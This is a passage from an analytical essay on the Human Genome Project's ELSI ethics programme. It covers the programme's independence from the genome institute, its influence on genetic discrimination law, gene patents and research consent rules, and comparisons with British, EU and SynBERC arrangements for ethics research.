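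The committee was unanimous, according to Human Genome News' *ELSI Report Now on HGMIS Web Site* (1996). It found, in NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, that the group's task was so broad that people were confused about its purpose, and that the group had given less advice on research grants than it might have. The committee also recorded "serious concerns" about the group's lack of resources and independence, its conflicts with the institute's own policy staff, and the staff's failure to share essential information. People disagreed strongly about how much the staff had withheld, and the committee chose not to settle the point.

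The committee recommended that a small panel review ELSI grants, that the NIH coordinate ethics work across its institutes, and that a new body under the health secretary take over policy on genetics. It thought the new body would be as independent as government could make it, but doubted that any critique of federal research from inside the government could be totally independent. It wanted the research grants to stay within the genome project so that ethics researchers would remain in touch with the science.

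The remaining members of the working group resigned in anticipation of the new arrangement, and by 1997 the group had stopped work. Its successor at the institute analysed the grants and helped plan future research, but did not have the same role in making policy.

### Was the evaluation a way to get rid of the group?

Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of these events. Collins may have ordered the evaluation to end a group whose agenda no longer suited the NIH. On this view, the group had been able to act almost like an independent commission, and the institute replaced it with advisers who had less influence and worked mainly on internal matters. On the second reading, the evaluation moved policy work to other committees, some of them at a higher level of government. Dolan and colleagues leave the reader to judge Collins's intentions, but add that few of the new bodies were truly independent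 of the NIH's priorities.

There is good evidence for the second reading. A House committee had recommended a separate advisory commission in 1992, four years before the dispute. Hanna argued in 1995 that the group lacked the authority, staff and breadth of membership to make policy. Juengst also wanted the group to stop acting like a commission, although he thought its proper job was to bring grantees and policymakers together. None of them was trying to help Collins in his dispute with Andrews. If Collins wanted a report that would end discussion of the subject, he chose the wrong people, because they asked for a more powerful committee with a larger budget.

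The timing supports the first reading. The evaluation began within three months of Andrews's resignation. The institute had a replacement group reviewing grants by July 1997, whereas the health secretary did not charter a committee on genetic testing until June 1998. The new arrangement was probably better suited to making policy, but it also removed a group that had publicly challenged Collins.

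Collins's motives remain uncertain, but the case that the advisory group was captured doesn't depend on them. He could veto its projects, add voting members and help choose its evaluators. Even a committee he had helped appoint had serious concerns about the group's independence. Under a director with better motives, the group would have been just as exposed to the next director, who would have had the same powers.

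### Did the grants silence researchers?

University researchers with ELSI grants were much better protected than the advisers. They had jobs elsewhere, they chose most of their own topics, and the director could not add a co-author to their books. Juengst defends the programme mainly by pointing to this arrangement, which he thinks kept researchers as far from government influence as anyone with public funding could be.

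Peer review was part of the protection. By 2000, an NIH office outside the genome institute was choosing the panels that scored research proposals, and the ELSI staff could attend the meetings but not take part in the review. This made it hard for the institute to fill a panel with friendly reviewers, but the director could still pass over a well-scored proposal.

Juengst admits to one "embarrassing political infringement". Officials cancelled a conference grant that reviewers had approved, which caused a national controversy, and later reinstated it. The news report he cites, from *Science* in 1993, was about a meeting on crime. He takes the outcry as a sign of how reliable the system usually was. It does show that publicly cancelling an approved grant could provoke a backlash. But a director who quietly declined to fund a similar proposal would have caused no outcry, so the case isn't evidence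 of how often that happened.

The cancelled meeting and the vetoed anthology both dealt with sensitive questions about behaviour, which is also suggestive, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. Juengst's word "political" implies that officials cancelled the meeting because they feared public controversy, not necessarily because genome scientists asked them to. Still, officials who fear controversy can restrict ethics research as effectively as scientists who want to protect their budgets.

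Juengst's best defence is his list of people the programme paid. Hilgartner began with the claim that the genome project would damage small laboratories, and later wrote about how the project and its ethics programme set priorities. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. The historian Lily Kay criticised the ideas about information that genome research relied on, and the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar used the project as the main case in his study of the limits of explaining biology through genes. After sitting through an ELSI review meeting, one geneticist said it was the only federal science programme he had seen that "feeds the dogs that bite it".

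Paul Billings is a smaller example. He published one of the most cited ELSI-funded articles, on genetic discrimination, and publicly faulted the programme for doing too little to create a "regulatory arena" (Benowitz, *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*).

These cases show that researchers could take the money and still criticise the project. Others may have softened their criticism, but we don't know how many, and Juengst naturally chose examples that helped his argument. The field was also small. Hanna found that the first grants, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight white men who were already specialists in genetics and ethics. Members of the working group appeared on some later grants, although she found no evidence that they had influenced the awards. Researchers in such a small field know who their future reviewers and colleagues are likely to be,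 and may be careful without any pressure from the institute.

The difference between advisers and grantees matters for AI because safety and ethics staff inside AI companies are in much the same position as the working group. Even if university grantees spoke freely, we would learn little from their record about how free those employees are.

### What would settle the question?

Juengst proposes looking for systematic differences of opinion between scholars with and without ELSI grants. He warns that not having a grant can influence scholars too, since those who fail to get one may become resentful, and those who reject government money on principle may be proud of doing so.

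A simple comparison of grantees with non-grantees would also mislead. The Council for Responsible Genetics declined to apply because it was already suspicious of the project, so if its members were more critical than grantees, that would show only that critics were less likely to apply. A better study would take applicants with similar scores, including winners and those who narrowly missed, and compare what they wrote about the genome project before and after the decision. If the winners became less critical while the others stayed much the same, that would be evidence that the money had influenced the winners.

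The same application records could show why the agenda had gaps. If researchers submitted hardly any proposals on commercial influence, the cause was probably the application form, a shortage of economists, or researchers guessing that such proposals would fail. If they submitted many and the panels scored them badly, the problem was peer review. If the panels scored them well and the institute still turned them down, the charge of capture would be much stronger. Dolan and colleagues suggest that a new review of the grants might find gaps "especially in areas that may be critical of genome science", but a review of successful proposals alone couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

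Letters and minutes would be more useful than statistics for understanding the 1996 dispute. They might show whether Collins had planned the evaluation before Andrews resigned, and why he vetoed the anthology. If he thought the book was too expensive or badly planned, the veto was ordinary management. If he feared that a book about genes and behaviour would embarrass the genome project, he suppressed ethics work to protect the science it was supposed to examine.

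## Did the reserved money change policy or science?

The ELSI programme probably did more to change how geneticists treat the people they study than to change American law. Dolan and colleagues give it some credit for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling against gene patents. But many others were also pressing for the law and the ruling, and both took well over a decade.

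### Insurance and jobs

In 1993 the programme's insurance task force recommended that insurers stop using any information about people's health, genetic or otherwise, to refuse cover or set its price. According to Juengst, Nancy Wexler briefed Hillary Clinton on the proposals between courses at an awards dinner. The Clinton administration put them in its health reform bill, which failed in Congress.

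Dolan and colleagues link this work to the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, which bars employers' group plans from using genetic information to decide who may join, or from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition in someone who isn't ill. The link is loose, because the law's main purpose was to let workers keep their insurance when they changed or left jobs. The law also fell far short of what the task force wanted. DeWeese (2002) points out in *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation* that insurers could still turn away people buying their own cover, or charge a whole group more because of one member's genes.

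A July 1995 workshop may have done more to shape the genetic clause. The working group held it with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a public-private partnership, and it produced recommendations specifically on genetic information a year before the law passed. But breast cancer campaigners had their own reasons to want such a clause, since scientists had just found genes that raise the risk of the disease.

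The programme's role in employment law is easier to see. In April 1991 the working group approached the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act at work, about healthy people with a genetic risk. The commission first answered that the Act gave them little protection. After three years of negotiation with ELSI grantees, the Justice Department and a Senate committee, the commission changed its position. Its 1995 guidance covered, for example, someone whom an employer treats as disabled because of a gene linked to colon cancer.

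Dolan and colleagues repeat a claim that ELSI influenced Congress to extend the Act, but only the commission's guidance had changed, and guidance does not bind the courts. In 1999 the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of disability in three unrelated cases, which left the protection in doubt.

A second workshop, in October 1996, preceded President Clinton's order barring federal agencies from using genetic information in employment decisions. The organisers published their recommendations in March 1997. That July, Clinton asked the Labor Department for a report on the subject, and he signed the order in February 2000.

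### The 2008 law

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act extended protection to people who buy their own health insurance and to workers outside the federal government. DeWeese tried to measure ELSI's influence on the Act's forerunners by checking six bills introduced in Congress in 1999 and 2000 against five of the workshops' recommendations, such as a ban on disclosing test results without consent. Three bills included all five, two included four, and one included two.

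The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone drafting a bill against genetic discrimination would forbid insurers to refuse cover or raise premiums, whether or not they had read the recommendations. DeWeese acknowledges that a match doesn't prove influence, so she also surveyed people who might know. Of the 39 she could reach, 19 replied, and 11 of those had worked on the bills or the recommendations. Seven of the 11 believed the bills included the recommendations, but only four reported giving or receiving any of the content. The most valuable reply came from Representative Louise Slaughter, who later sponsored the House bill that became the 2008 law. She said she had exchanged information in person.

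None of the six bills passed. By May 2001, more than 100 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the March of Dimes, had endorsed Slaughter's next bill, and about 225 of the House's 435 members had co-sponsored it. Opponents thought that existing law was adequate and that a new one would encourage lawsuits against employers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Discrimination*. The law passed thirteen years after the first workshop, and for much of that time Congress had plenty of proposals but lacked the votes or the will to pass one.

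The genome institute also worked on the issue through its policy office, which was separate from the ELSI grants and helped develop legislative proposals, as NHGRI explains. The introduction to a keynote by Hudson (2002), the institute's policy director, credits her with leading efforts to identify barriers such as genetic discrimination. The institute needed volunteers for its studies, so it would have had a reason to support a law even without an ethics budget.

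The law also separates genetic information from other health information, a distinction the 1993 task force had wanted to abandon. The task force argued that it was becoming indefensible because most common diseases have both genetic and environmental causes. So the programme's experts had supplied arguments for a law on genetic discrimination, but also an argument against treating genetic information separately.

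### Gene patents

Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that isolating naturally occurring DNA doesn't make it patentable. According to Dolan and colleagues, the health secretary's advisory committee on genetics drew on ELSI research in a report that became part of the evidence against Myriad.

ELSI's contribution came late. The programme listed patents among its topics in 1990 but issued no targeted call on intellectual property until 2005. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Boyer and McEwen write that it could not have a major influence until it funded a centre at Duke University whose staff understood the science, the law and the economics. The ruling came 23 years after the programme first listed patents.

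The American Civil Liberties Union and the Public Patent Foundation brought the case in 2009 on behalf of scientific associations, researchers and patients. The Justice Department told the courts that isolated, unmodified DNA should not be patentable. The legal question was whether such DNA is a product of nature, but the advisory committee's report dealt mainly with how patents affected access to genetic tests. The research may have helped persuade people that the patents were worth fighting, but the Court could have reached the same decision without it.

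### Rules for research

Jean McEwen says in Benowitz that ELSI has most influenced how scientists conduct genomics research. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that it changed policy, partly because the people who had to change their behaviour worked close to the programme.

The clearest case involved a question that was never on the programme's priority list. Geneticists looking for disease genes often study large families, but federal research rules did not specify whether geneticists could recruit people through their relatives, or what should happen when one member withdrew. Scientists and patients raised these problems at an ELSI conference in February 1991. Participants at a meeting in June 1992 found that research groups had made up their own conflicting rules. That October, the genome institute and the NIH office that interprets the federal rules brought geneticists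 and ELSI grantees together. Within a year, and less than three years after the 1991 conference, the office had added a chapter to the guidebook it sends to every research ethics board in the country.

The programme also affected the genome project. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first reference genome would come from one person. The scientists saw little danger because the sample was anonymous, but ELSI researchers warned that if anyone identified the donor, the donor's relatives could be harmed too. The agencies drew up a new consent procedure and recruited more donors, which took some extra time.

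Rules on stored tissue took longer. Researchers had assumed that they needed no consent to study samples without names attached. After several ELSI studies and a joint meeting with the Centers for Disease Control, a group of experts recommended in 1995 that researchers go back to the donors for consent or obtain a formal waiver. Many scientists objected to the expense. Boyer and McEwen say the recommendations became the foundation for many of today's consent procedures and led to stricter rules on access to genomic data, including a 2014 NIH policy. They also think scientists changed their minds largely because identifying people from their DNA had become so easy.

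Sequencing created another problem, because it can reveal health risks that nobody was looking for. Wolf, Burke and Koenig note in *Mapping the Ethics of Translational Genomics* that research projects now commonly produce findings that may matter to participants and their relatives. In a consortium formed in 2011, ELSI researchers wanted to limit what doctors passed on, while some clinicians felt obliged to tell even patients who did not want to know. According to Boyer and McEwen, the consortium's evidence on patients' reactions and its legal analysis led the American College of Medical Genetics to revise its recommendations. The College was already working on the issue and the decision was its own, so ELSI researchers influenced the content of the recommendations more than whether the College issued any.

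Juengst adds a case in which ethical objections held back a whole project, a plan by population geneticists to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. William Schneider, a historian with ELSI funding, correctly predicted a political backlash in poorer countries, and the NIH and the Department of Energy declined to fund the work. The backlash might well have stopped the project even without his prediction.

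### Why credit is hard to assign

We can't tell which of these changes would have happened anyway, because there was no comparable American genome project without an ethics budget. The long delays make this harder, since over thirteen or twenty-three years campaigners, courts or new technology could have produced the same result. The delays also make early evaluation misleading. By 1993 the ELSI programme's visible products were mostly conferences and academic publications. A later review by NHGRI concluded that some early projects had done little more than identify issues and start discussion among ELSI researchers.

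Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Juengst, Boyer and McEwen all ran the programme. Mildred Cho, who co-wrote the article that credits ELSI with helping to defeat Myriad, had done some of ELSI's early research on patents. Insiders are useful sources because they know who attended which meeting, but their accounts are most convincing where dated documents support them, as with the guidebook on family studies.

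AI safety research would be even harder to evaluate, because if it prevents a catastrophe, nobody can be sure that one would have happened without it.

### Should policy results be the test?

Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, thought the programme had no clear route from its findings to policy. Hanna complained that grantees wrote for journals and academic presses that few policymakers read. One grantee listed eight books and articles funded by the programme. Another expected the facts to reach "a general audience of intelligent readers".

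A House committee had made much the same complaint in 1992. At a 1991 hearing, Representative Bob Wise asked the director of the NIH, Bernadine Healy, how a valuable proposal from ELSI research would get to Congress. Healy replied that the reports were open to everyone, but that a specific proposal for legislation would go through the health department and perhaps to the White House. Some engineers, clinicians and activists complained that the programme looked like welfare for underemployed philosophers.

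Juengst called the complaint about missing routes into policy "quite mysterious", because ELSI researchers and staff were already reaching policymakers through task forces, professional bodies, the press and personal contacts. He thought the programme should build a body of knowledge and a community of experts, and leave others to use both to make policy.

The institute never quite settled whether researchers should carry their own findings into policy. In 2003 its advisers proposed that researchers produce knowledge and the institute's policy office pass it on. But NHGRI's *Box 5 Ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI)* called for "translational ELSI research" that would directly inform policy and practice. The institute also required its Centers of Excellence to translate their findings into policy as well as train researchers.

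Researchers from seven of these centres objected to being judged that way. Burke, Appelbaum and colleagues (2015), in *The translational potential of research on the ethical, legal, and social implications*, warned against requiring ELSI research to show a direct effect on policy. Burke (2014), in *Translating “ELSI” into Policy*, explains that policymakers weigh many things besides evidence, so a good study may not change policy. She would judge researchers by the quality of their work and their efforts to communicate it, and wants universities to count policy briefs towards promotion.

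The centres' researchers obviously benefit from this standard, but it is a fair one for individual grants. Burke treats the return on the whole programme as a separate question. She suggests counting citations in policy documents, policy discussions that researchers take part in, and new concepts or draft policies that come out of their work. These measures would show whether policymakers used the research, though not whether they would have decided differently without it. Dolan and colleagues agree with Burke, but want the funder to say clearly who is responsible for getting findings to policymakers. They say that if this is the researchers' job, the funder should train and support people to do it.

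### A new research field

The least disputed result of the set-aside is a community of trained researchers and a literature that barely existed before. An early count by NHGRI listed more than 150 articles and books from over 125 projects and related activities, and ELSI scholars around the world have since produced thousands. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* (Bell, Ancillotti, Coathup and colleagues, 2016) describes ELSI as starting to become a field in its own right after 25 years of funding. *ELSIcon2024* (Dolan, Cho and Lee, 2025) reports on the field's sixth congress.

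A research field can grow without helping people outside it much, but its past work is useful when a question suddenly becomes urgent. In the 1990s, some people dismissed ELSI projects on altering human embryos as fanciful. Boyer and McEwen say this work now informs the debate over gene editing.

### Did ethics research exaggerate the harm?

Researchers who study the effects of a new technology have to describe harms before they happen, and may overstate them. Dolan and colleagues report that critics accuse ELSI researchers of "ethics hype", or basing recommendations on speculation and so misleading the public, encouraging bad policy and turning people against promising science. In the 1990s, clinical geneticists similarly complained that some ELSI studies dwelt on the risks of genetic information and made it seem uniquely frightening.

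The evidence of genetic discrimination was thin. DeWeese describes a 1992 study by Paul Billings and colleagues that found 41 possible incidents in 29 cases. In a 1996 survey of 332 members of genetic support groups, 22 percent believed that they or an affected relative had been unable to get health insurance because of a genetic disorder. Some of those relatives were probably already ill, which is a different problem from discrimination against healthy people with a risky gene. DeWeese, who is sympathetic to the programme, accepts that such studies don't show widespread discrimination.

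Fear of discrimination was much more common. In a 1998 survey of 1,000 American adults, 63 percent said they would probably or definitely refuse a genetic test if insurers or employers could see the result. Supporters of the new laws argued that legal protection would reassure these people. But if discrimination was rare, publicity about it may have discouraged some of them from taking tests that could have helped them. Nobody has shown how much of the fear came from ELSI research. Boyer and McEwen report that some ELSI scholars blamed the fear on genetics enthusiasts, who had encouraged the idea that genes determine almost everything about a person's health.

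Critics also accused ELSI researchers of exaggerating when the researchers called in 1995 for stricter consent rules for stored tissue. Their concern has held up well. Police now identify suspects by combining DNA ancestry data with public records and leads from relatives, and most geneticists accept the rules that their predecessors opposed.

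## Did independent funders and commissions do better?

Ethics researchers who work outside a science programme are harder for its managers to silence, but they may find it harder to talk to its scientists, and their funding may depend on people with no special interest in ethics. Britain, the European Union and the US government all tried some form of separation. The outside researchers and advisers usually managed to reach scientists and officials, but they had more trouble keeping their funding or their official role.

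A group can separate itself most completely from a funder by refusing its money, as the Council for Responsible Genetics did with ELSI grants. Juengst heard about the refusal in 1990 from Jonathan Beckwith, the sceptical biologist whom Watson wanted as an adviser, so the campaigners' views still reached the programme's staff. But refusal protects a group from only one funder, and it leaves the programme with applicants who are friendlier to it.

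### Britain's genomics network

In 2002 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the public body that funds British social science, began paying for three university centres on the social and economic effects of genomics. The ESRC told Parliament that the centres' grants for the first five years were £4.3 million for Cesagen at Lancaster and Cardiff, £2.5 million for Egenis at Exeter, and £2.14 million for Innogen at Edinburgh and the Open University. Together they received about £1.8 million a year, just over 2 percent of what the ESRC spent on research in 2004–05. A fourth centre, the Genomics Forum in Edinburgh, opened in 2004 to connect the researchers with scientists, officials and the public.

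No genome scientist controlled these grants, so nobody in Collins's position could have vetoed a book. The ESRC funded a new centre for five years, and for another five if a mid-term review went well. But after that, a centre had to compete with the rest of social science for more money. The ESRC judged bids partly on "the relative priority of the subject area", so a genomics centre could do excellent work and still lose to one on migration or elections. ELSI researchers in the United States don't have to compete this way, because the law reserves a share of funding for them.

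The Forum gained access to scientists more easily than one might expect. Emma Frow, a biologist who joined in 2006, set up its work on plant genomics. Frow (2009) explains in *A Forum for 'Doing Society and Genomics'* that she began by recruiting three senior plant scientists and a government conservation adviser and asking which issues mattered to them, rather than seeking an audience for finished research. They then held workshops of about thirty people each, including officials, companies and campaign groups. One of the four later hired a social scientist at his own institution, and another spent a week at the Forum and began an article with researchers from three of the network's centres. Engineers and biologists at Edinburgh also asked the Forum for help with the social questions around synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological systems. That led to a national network of about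 fifty members.

Frow was describing her own project, and the scientists she recruited were already curious about social science, so we can't tell from her account whether the Forum could have got anything from a laboratory that preferred to be left alone. She also let the outside experts help decide the scope of the work. Scientists can therefore influence an ethics agenda even when they don't pay for it, though the Forum was free to stop inviting them.

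The network also had contact with policymakers. In 2006 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hired Innogen to develop scenarios for health care in 2030. In 2008 the Forum and the Human Genetics Commission, which advised the British government, ran a citizens' enquiry into the police use of DNA. According to ESRC Genomics Forum (2013), the commission based a public consultation on the ten concerns in the enquiry's report. The Forum's staff chose good examples, but neither shows that the government changed a policy.

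### How the network ended

The network held its last conference in spring 2013. The ESRC's chief executive, Paul Boyle, told the audience that funding the network had been a very wise choice, and that it would take years to know exactly how successful it had been. Progress Educational Trust's *Genomes and Societies* (2013) reported that the funding stopped at the end of May. This was probably routine, since the network had lasted slightly longer than the ten years an ESRC centre could normally expect without winning a new competition. There is no sign that anyone was punishing the researchers for their findings.

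The Forum closed, while the other three centres planned to continue in some form. Innogen was moving from genomics to innovation in the life sciences more broadly, with money from other funders. Cesagen was to continue at Cardiff without its formal partnership with Lancaster. These changes made sense for centres that needed new money, but they meant that fewer people would study genomics full-time.

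In *EGN Conference 2013*, Christine Knight (2013), a research fellow at the Forum, attributed much of the network's success to the job security it offered. Her own five-year contract was extremely unusual for a junior researcher, and she believed that such contracts gave people room to be creative. The centres had seen 89 doctoral students through to completion, and at a conference session Knight wrote about, on the network's "people legacy", four of them spoke about their successful careers. But Knight was about to lose her job when she wrote, and several of the Forum's staff still didn't know where they would work next.

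In a later review, the ESRC found that some of its other centres also faced a "cliff-edge" when their grants ended and could not make the most of their research, according to WiredGov's *Eight ESRC research centres granted transition funding under new model*. The ESRC had made this problem worse by cutting the maximum term from ten years to five to save money, and it introduced transition grants to address it. An independent funder can treat its researchers well for a decade and still waste some of what they have learned by ending their funding too suddenly.

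The ESRC paid for impact evaluations of the genomics centres in 2014 and 2015, after the network had closed and too late for the results to influence a decision about keeping it. CRFR's *Impact evaluations of genomic centres* describes a plan to take three cases from each centre, trace the steps from a research finding to its effects, and check the researchers' account against that of the people who used the work. This is a sensible way to learn how research reaches policy, but three cases can't show how much of a centre's work had any effect.

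### A general budget line in Europe

The European Union reserved money for research on science and society without tying it to a particular science. Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, gave €462 million of its roughly €77 billion to a separate part called Science with and for Society. That was only 0.6 percent of the total, but at €66 million a year it was far more money than ELSI had. Ethics shared it with the other themes that Dolan and colleagues list, which were public engagement, open access, gender and science education, and the programme had to cover every field that the EU funded.

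The European Commission also wanted "responsible research and innovation" to run through all of Horizon 2020, and it put the Science with and for Society programme in charge of this. The arrangement was weak because people running the other 99.4 percent of the budget could treat responsible research as that programme's job.

Two earlier EU programmes included similar budget lines under other names, but Horizon Europe, which began in 2021, has no direct equivalent. Some of the work continues under a broader heading for strengthening European research. The EU writes a new research programme every seven years, and supporters of a small general line have to justify it again each time, so it is easy to drop even if the research is good.

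### Why Congress wanted a commission

Unlike grantees, members of a commission are supposed to agree on recommendations and deliver them to the government. In April 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations said that ELSI was well designed to support research and education, but complained that neither the NIH nor the Department of Energy had set a clear timetable, goal or priorities, or had a way to turn the research into recommendations (Hanna 1995, in *Society's Choices*). The committee wanted the health and energy secretaries to create a formal advisory commission on genetics to develop those recommendations.

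The committee's best argument was that groups such as insurers, employers and disabled people "must be involved in developing a genetic information policy agenda", even though researchers can decide what to study without consulting them. ELSI's working group had made insurance a priority when it had no members from the insurance industry or consumer groups. It later brought both into its insurance task force, which partly answers the complaint.

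Juengst objects that the House committee ignored the working group's efforts. He also notes that the hearing behind the report was one of a series meant to build support for a national data protection board, which Congress never created. The committee's members may have been looking for gaps that a new body could fill. Still, they may have been right about the gap, since Hanna reached much the same conclusion.

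Hanna argues that grants are too slow, using cystic fibrosis screening as an example. The ELSI programme asked for studies of carrier screening in April 1991, and researchers started work in 1992. That August the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research agency, published a report on the same subject with options for legislators. By early 1993, while the grantees were still working, the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate had died down.

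However, they were studying how patients and families react to a test, which takes longer than reviewing what experts already know. Hanna credits them with setting a precedent for looking at psychological effects in clinical studies, and the National Cancer Institute soon did something similar for a gene linked to cancer. Doctors needed this research even though it was too slow for Congress, which needed a quick report.

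### What the commissions achieved

In the early 1980s a presidential commission on medical ethics produced two reports on genetics, with very different results. Its report on gene therapy distinguished changes to ordinary body cells, which a patient's children don't inherit, from changes to eggs and sperm, which they do. Legislators could then see that some gene therapy was morally no different from other treatments, and they dropped plans for a law. An NIH committee that already reviewed genetic engineering agreed in April 1983 to take on the subject and adopted guidelines in 1986. The commission's report on genetic screening also identified the right issues, according to Hanna, but it was neglected for eight years until the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene revived the debate. The gene therapy report probably had more effect partly because an existing committee could act on it straight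 away.

The gene therapy report impressed Al Gore, then a House member, who pressed for a permanent body. In 1985 Congress created a Biomedical Ethics Board of twelve legislators, split equally by party and chamber. The board appointed a committee of fourteen advisers, who were supposed to report on human genetic engineering, though one witness told them in 1989 that seventeen reports on gene therapy already existed. The legislators could not resolve their conflict over abortion, and the committee ended without publishing anything.

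After the dispute of 1996, the health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998 and replaced it in 2002 with one on genetics, health and society. Both reported to the secretary, so the genome institute's director could no longer veto projects. The later committee, which wrote the report on gene patents, closed in 2011, two years before the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad. Under federal law, such a committee's charter normally expires after two years unless the government renews it, so a health secretary can close one without asking Congress.

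### Juengst's "un-commission"

Juengst thought the people calling for a commission misunderstood what ELSI was good at. He called the grants programme an "un-commission", a lasting source of support for researchers and others who would each work on policy in their own area. Genetics raised problems for legislatures, hospitals, professional bodies and the public, and he did not believe any single body could solve them all in fifteen years. A new privacy law would soon be out of date without people who knew enough to revise it. He compared the task to a civil rights campaign, which needs a committed and informed movement before it can achieve major legal change.

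He also had a low opinion of commissions. He wrote that they "come and go" and are captive to politics while they last. Their members work to a fixed remit and can miss problems outside it. Grantees can follow a subject for years, and the First Amendment gives them more protection if they reach an unwelcome conclusion.

His best evidence is what followed the new guidebook chapter on family studies, a subject outside the programme's original priorities. An alliance of patient groups turned the chapter's advice into a brochure of questions for families to ask researchers, and sent it to its two hundred member organisations. Biology editors condemned the common practice of altering family trees in journals to disguise the people in them, closely following the reasoning of Madison Powers, a philosopher with an ELSI grant who had come across the problem while thinking about genetic privacy. A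 commission with a fixed agenda could easily have missed these issues.

Juengst's argument is less convincing when the government needs an answer by a particular date. He liked that the people who mattered in the family studies case were "unplanned and unpredictable", but a legislator can't plan around that. An un-commission is also less independent of the science than the ESRC centres were, because the genome institute still decides which grants to fund. And Juengst admitted that grantees would keep watching an issue only "as long as the funding is there!"

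Funders can support both research grants and advisory committees. On gene patents, ELSI grantees did the research and the advisory committee put it into an official report. The grantees had no official position from which to present their findings, and the committee would have had less to report without that research.

### What made a programme last?

The British network, the EU budget line and the genetics committees all support the idea that separation makes ethics work less permanent. They give much less support to the idea that it limits access to scientists and policymakers. Frow worked closely with senior scientists from outside their institutions, and the presidential commission changed how Congress and the NIH handled gene therapy.

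Ethics bodies close to the science did not always last either. ELSI's working group sat inside the genome project and was gone by 1997, having lasted less time than the British network. The grants programme survived because Congress had written its 5 percent share into law. But a law did not protect the Office of Technology Assessment, a statutory body independent of every science agency, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. ELSI researchers also benefit from sharing a budget with genome research, which legislators want to fund for its own sake.

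So money from a science budget seems to last longer, while an outside funder better protects researchers from the scientists they study. A legislature could in principle provide both advantages by fixing a share of the science budget in law and giving it to an outside body to spend, but none of these programmes was set up that way.

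## Does placing ethicists inside the project work better?

Advice about ethics is of little use to scientists who can no longer change their plans. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a Stanford researcher who thought an ethics panel's questions about data collection could have changed the project if the data had not already been collected. Embedded ethics tries to avoid this problem by having ethicists or social scientists join a project at the beginning, while the team is still choosing its questions, data and the people it will study.

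The genome project's ethics grants mostly supported work done alongside the science. iGEM's *Human Practices History* (2017), written for a student competition in engineering biology, argues that this research in effect examined what society needed to change in response to new science. An ethicist in the laboratory can also ask the scientists to change their work.

Embedding ethicists in a project exposes them to all three channels of capture at once, because they share colleagues, research questions and a budget with the people they are supposed to examine.

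### Human Practices at SynBERC

In 2006 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, a group of university laboratories led from Berkeley by the chemical engineer Jay Keasling. It aimed to turn biology into an engineering discipline, so that scientists could design microbes to make drugs or fuels. The NSF required the centre to include research on ethics, security and social effects.

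SynBERC made this work one of its four core research programmes, or thrusts, and named it Human Practices. Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, headed it and worked closely with Gaymon Bennett, a younger colleague. According to OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, the thrust was split between Kenneth Oye of MIT, who ran applied research on intellectual property and on security, environmental and health risks, and Rabinow, who ran fundamental research on ethics.

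Rabinow and Bennett thought the genome project's approach had come too late in the scientific process. *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* (Sharp, 2012) summarises their reasons. Synthetic biology was already a large commercial enterprise, so decisions about funding and ownership affected what scientists researched and who profited from it. Its risks were also hard to foresee, so a list of dangerous experiments would not be enough. Rabinow and Bennett wanted to work with biologists throughout the research, and to judge it partly by whether it helped people flourish. In a review of Rabinow and Bennett's 2012 book *Designing Human Practices*, the British researchers Balmer and Bulpin say the pair wanted a significant, if not complete, change in how scientists see themselves and their work.

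The biologists had not asked for this. Rabinow and Bennett report that their concerns met with dismissal, lack of interest and sometimes open hostility.

The dispute became public in October 2011, in a New York Times story by Jennifer Gollan that the campaign group GMWatch reposted as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). Rabinow told Gollan that he had used memos, published papers and conversations with Keasling to propose practical ways to improve security and prepare for accidents, and that the centre had largely ignored them. He called the centre's scientists "profoundly irresponsible". He feared that someone could order harmless-looking pieces of DNA and assemble them into a deadly virus, because the companies that made the DNA could not tell what the pieces would do together.

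Keasling replied that Rabinow had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. He said that synthetic biologists policed themselves diligently, and that the idea of a terrorist getting customised DNA from a company was "kind of far-fetched". The centre added that its DNA and proteins were the same as those biologists had used since the 1970s.

Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, complained that Rabinow never wrote a practical handbook that scientists and companies could understand, and that companies in the project never got the advice they had requested on how to talk to the public after a disaster. Rabinow answered that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

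The NSF sided mostly with the centre. In March 2010 it reported that parts of the research on security and risk seemed "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental", and that progress would require a change in leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow as head of the thrust. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left.

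Sharp, who sympathises with Rabinow, calls his removal mysterious and largely unexplained. The NSF refused to discuss its reasons with Gollan, but its 2010 report explains much of the decision. The agency wanted usable security work and thought it was not getting enough. It is less clear why the NSF expected this work from Rabinow, since the centre's own description put applied security research under Oye. Rabinow headed the whole thrust, so he may have been responsible for both halves, but an anthropologist hired to study how a new science develops will naturally spend much of his time observing.

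Costa's account is the most convincing because it blames both sides. He said the biologists were waiting for Rabinow to lead, while Rabinow was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. A clearer handbook would have helped, but Keasling had little reason to act on it if he thought the main danger was far-fetched.

Rabinow's part of the project was also small. Gollan reports that Rabinow was paid about $723,000 over five years, when the NSF had granted SynBERC about $23.3 million. That is roughly 3 percent, the same share that ELSI started with.

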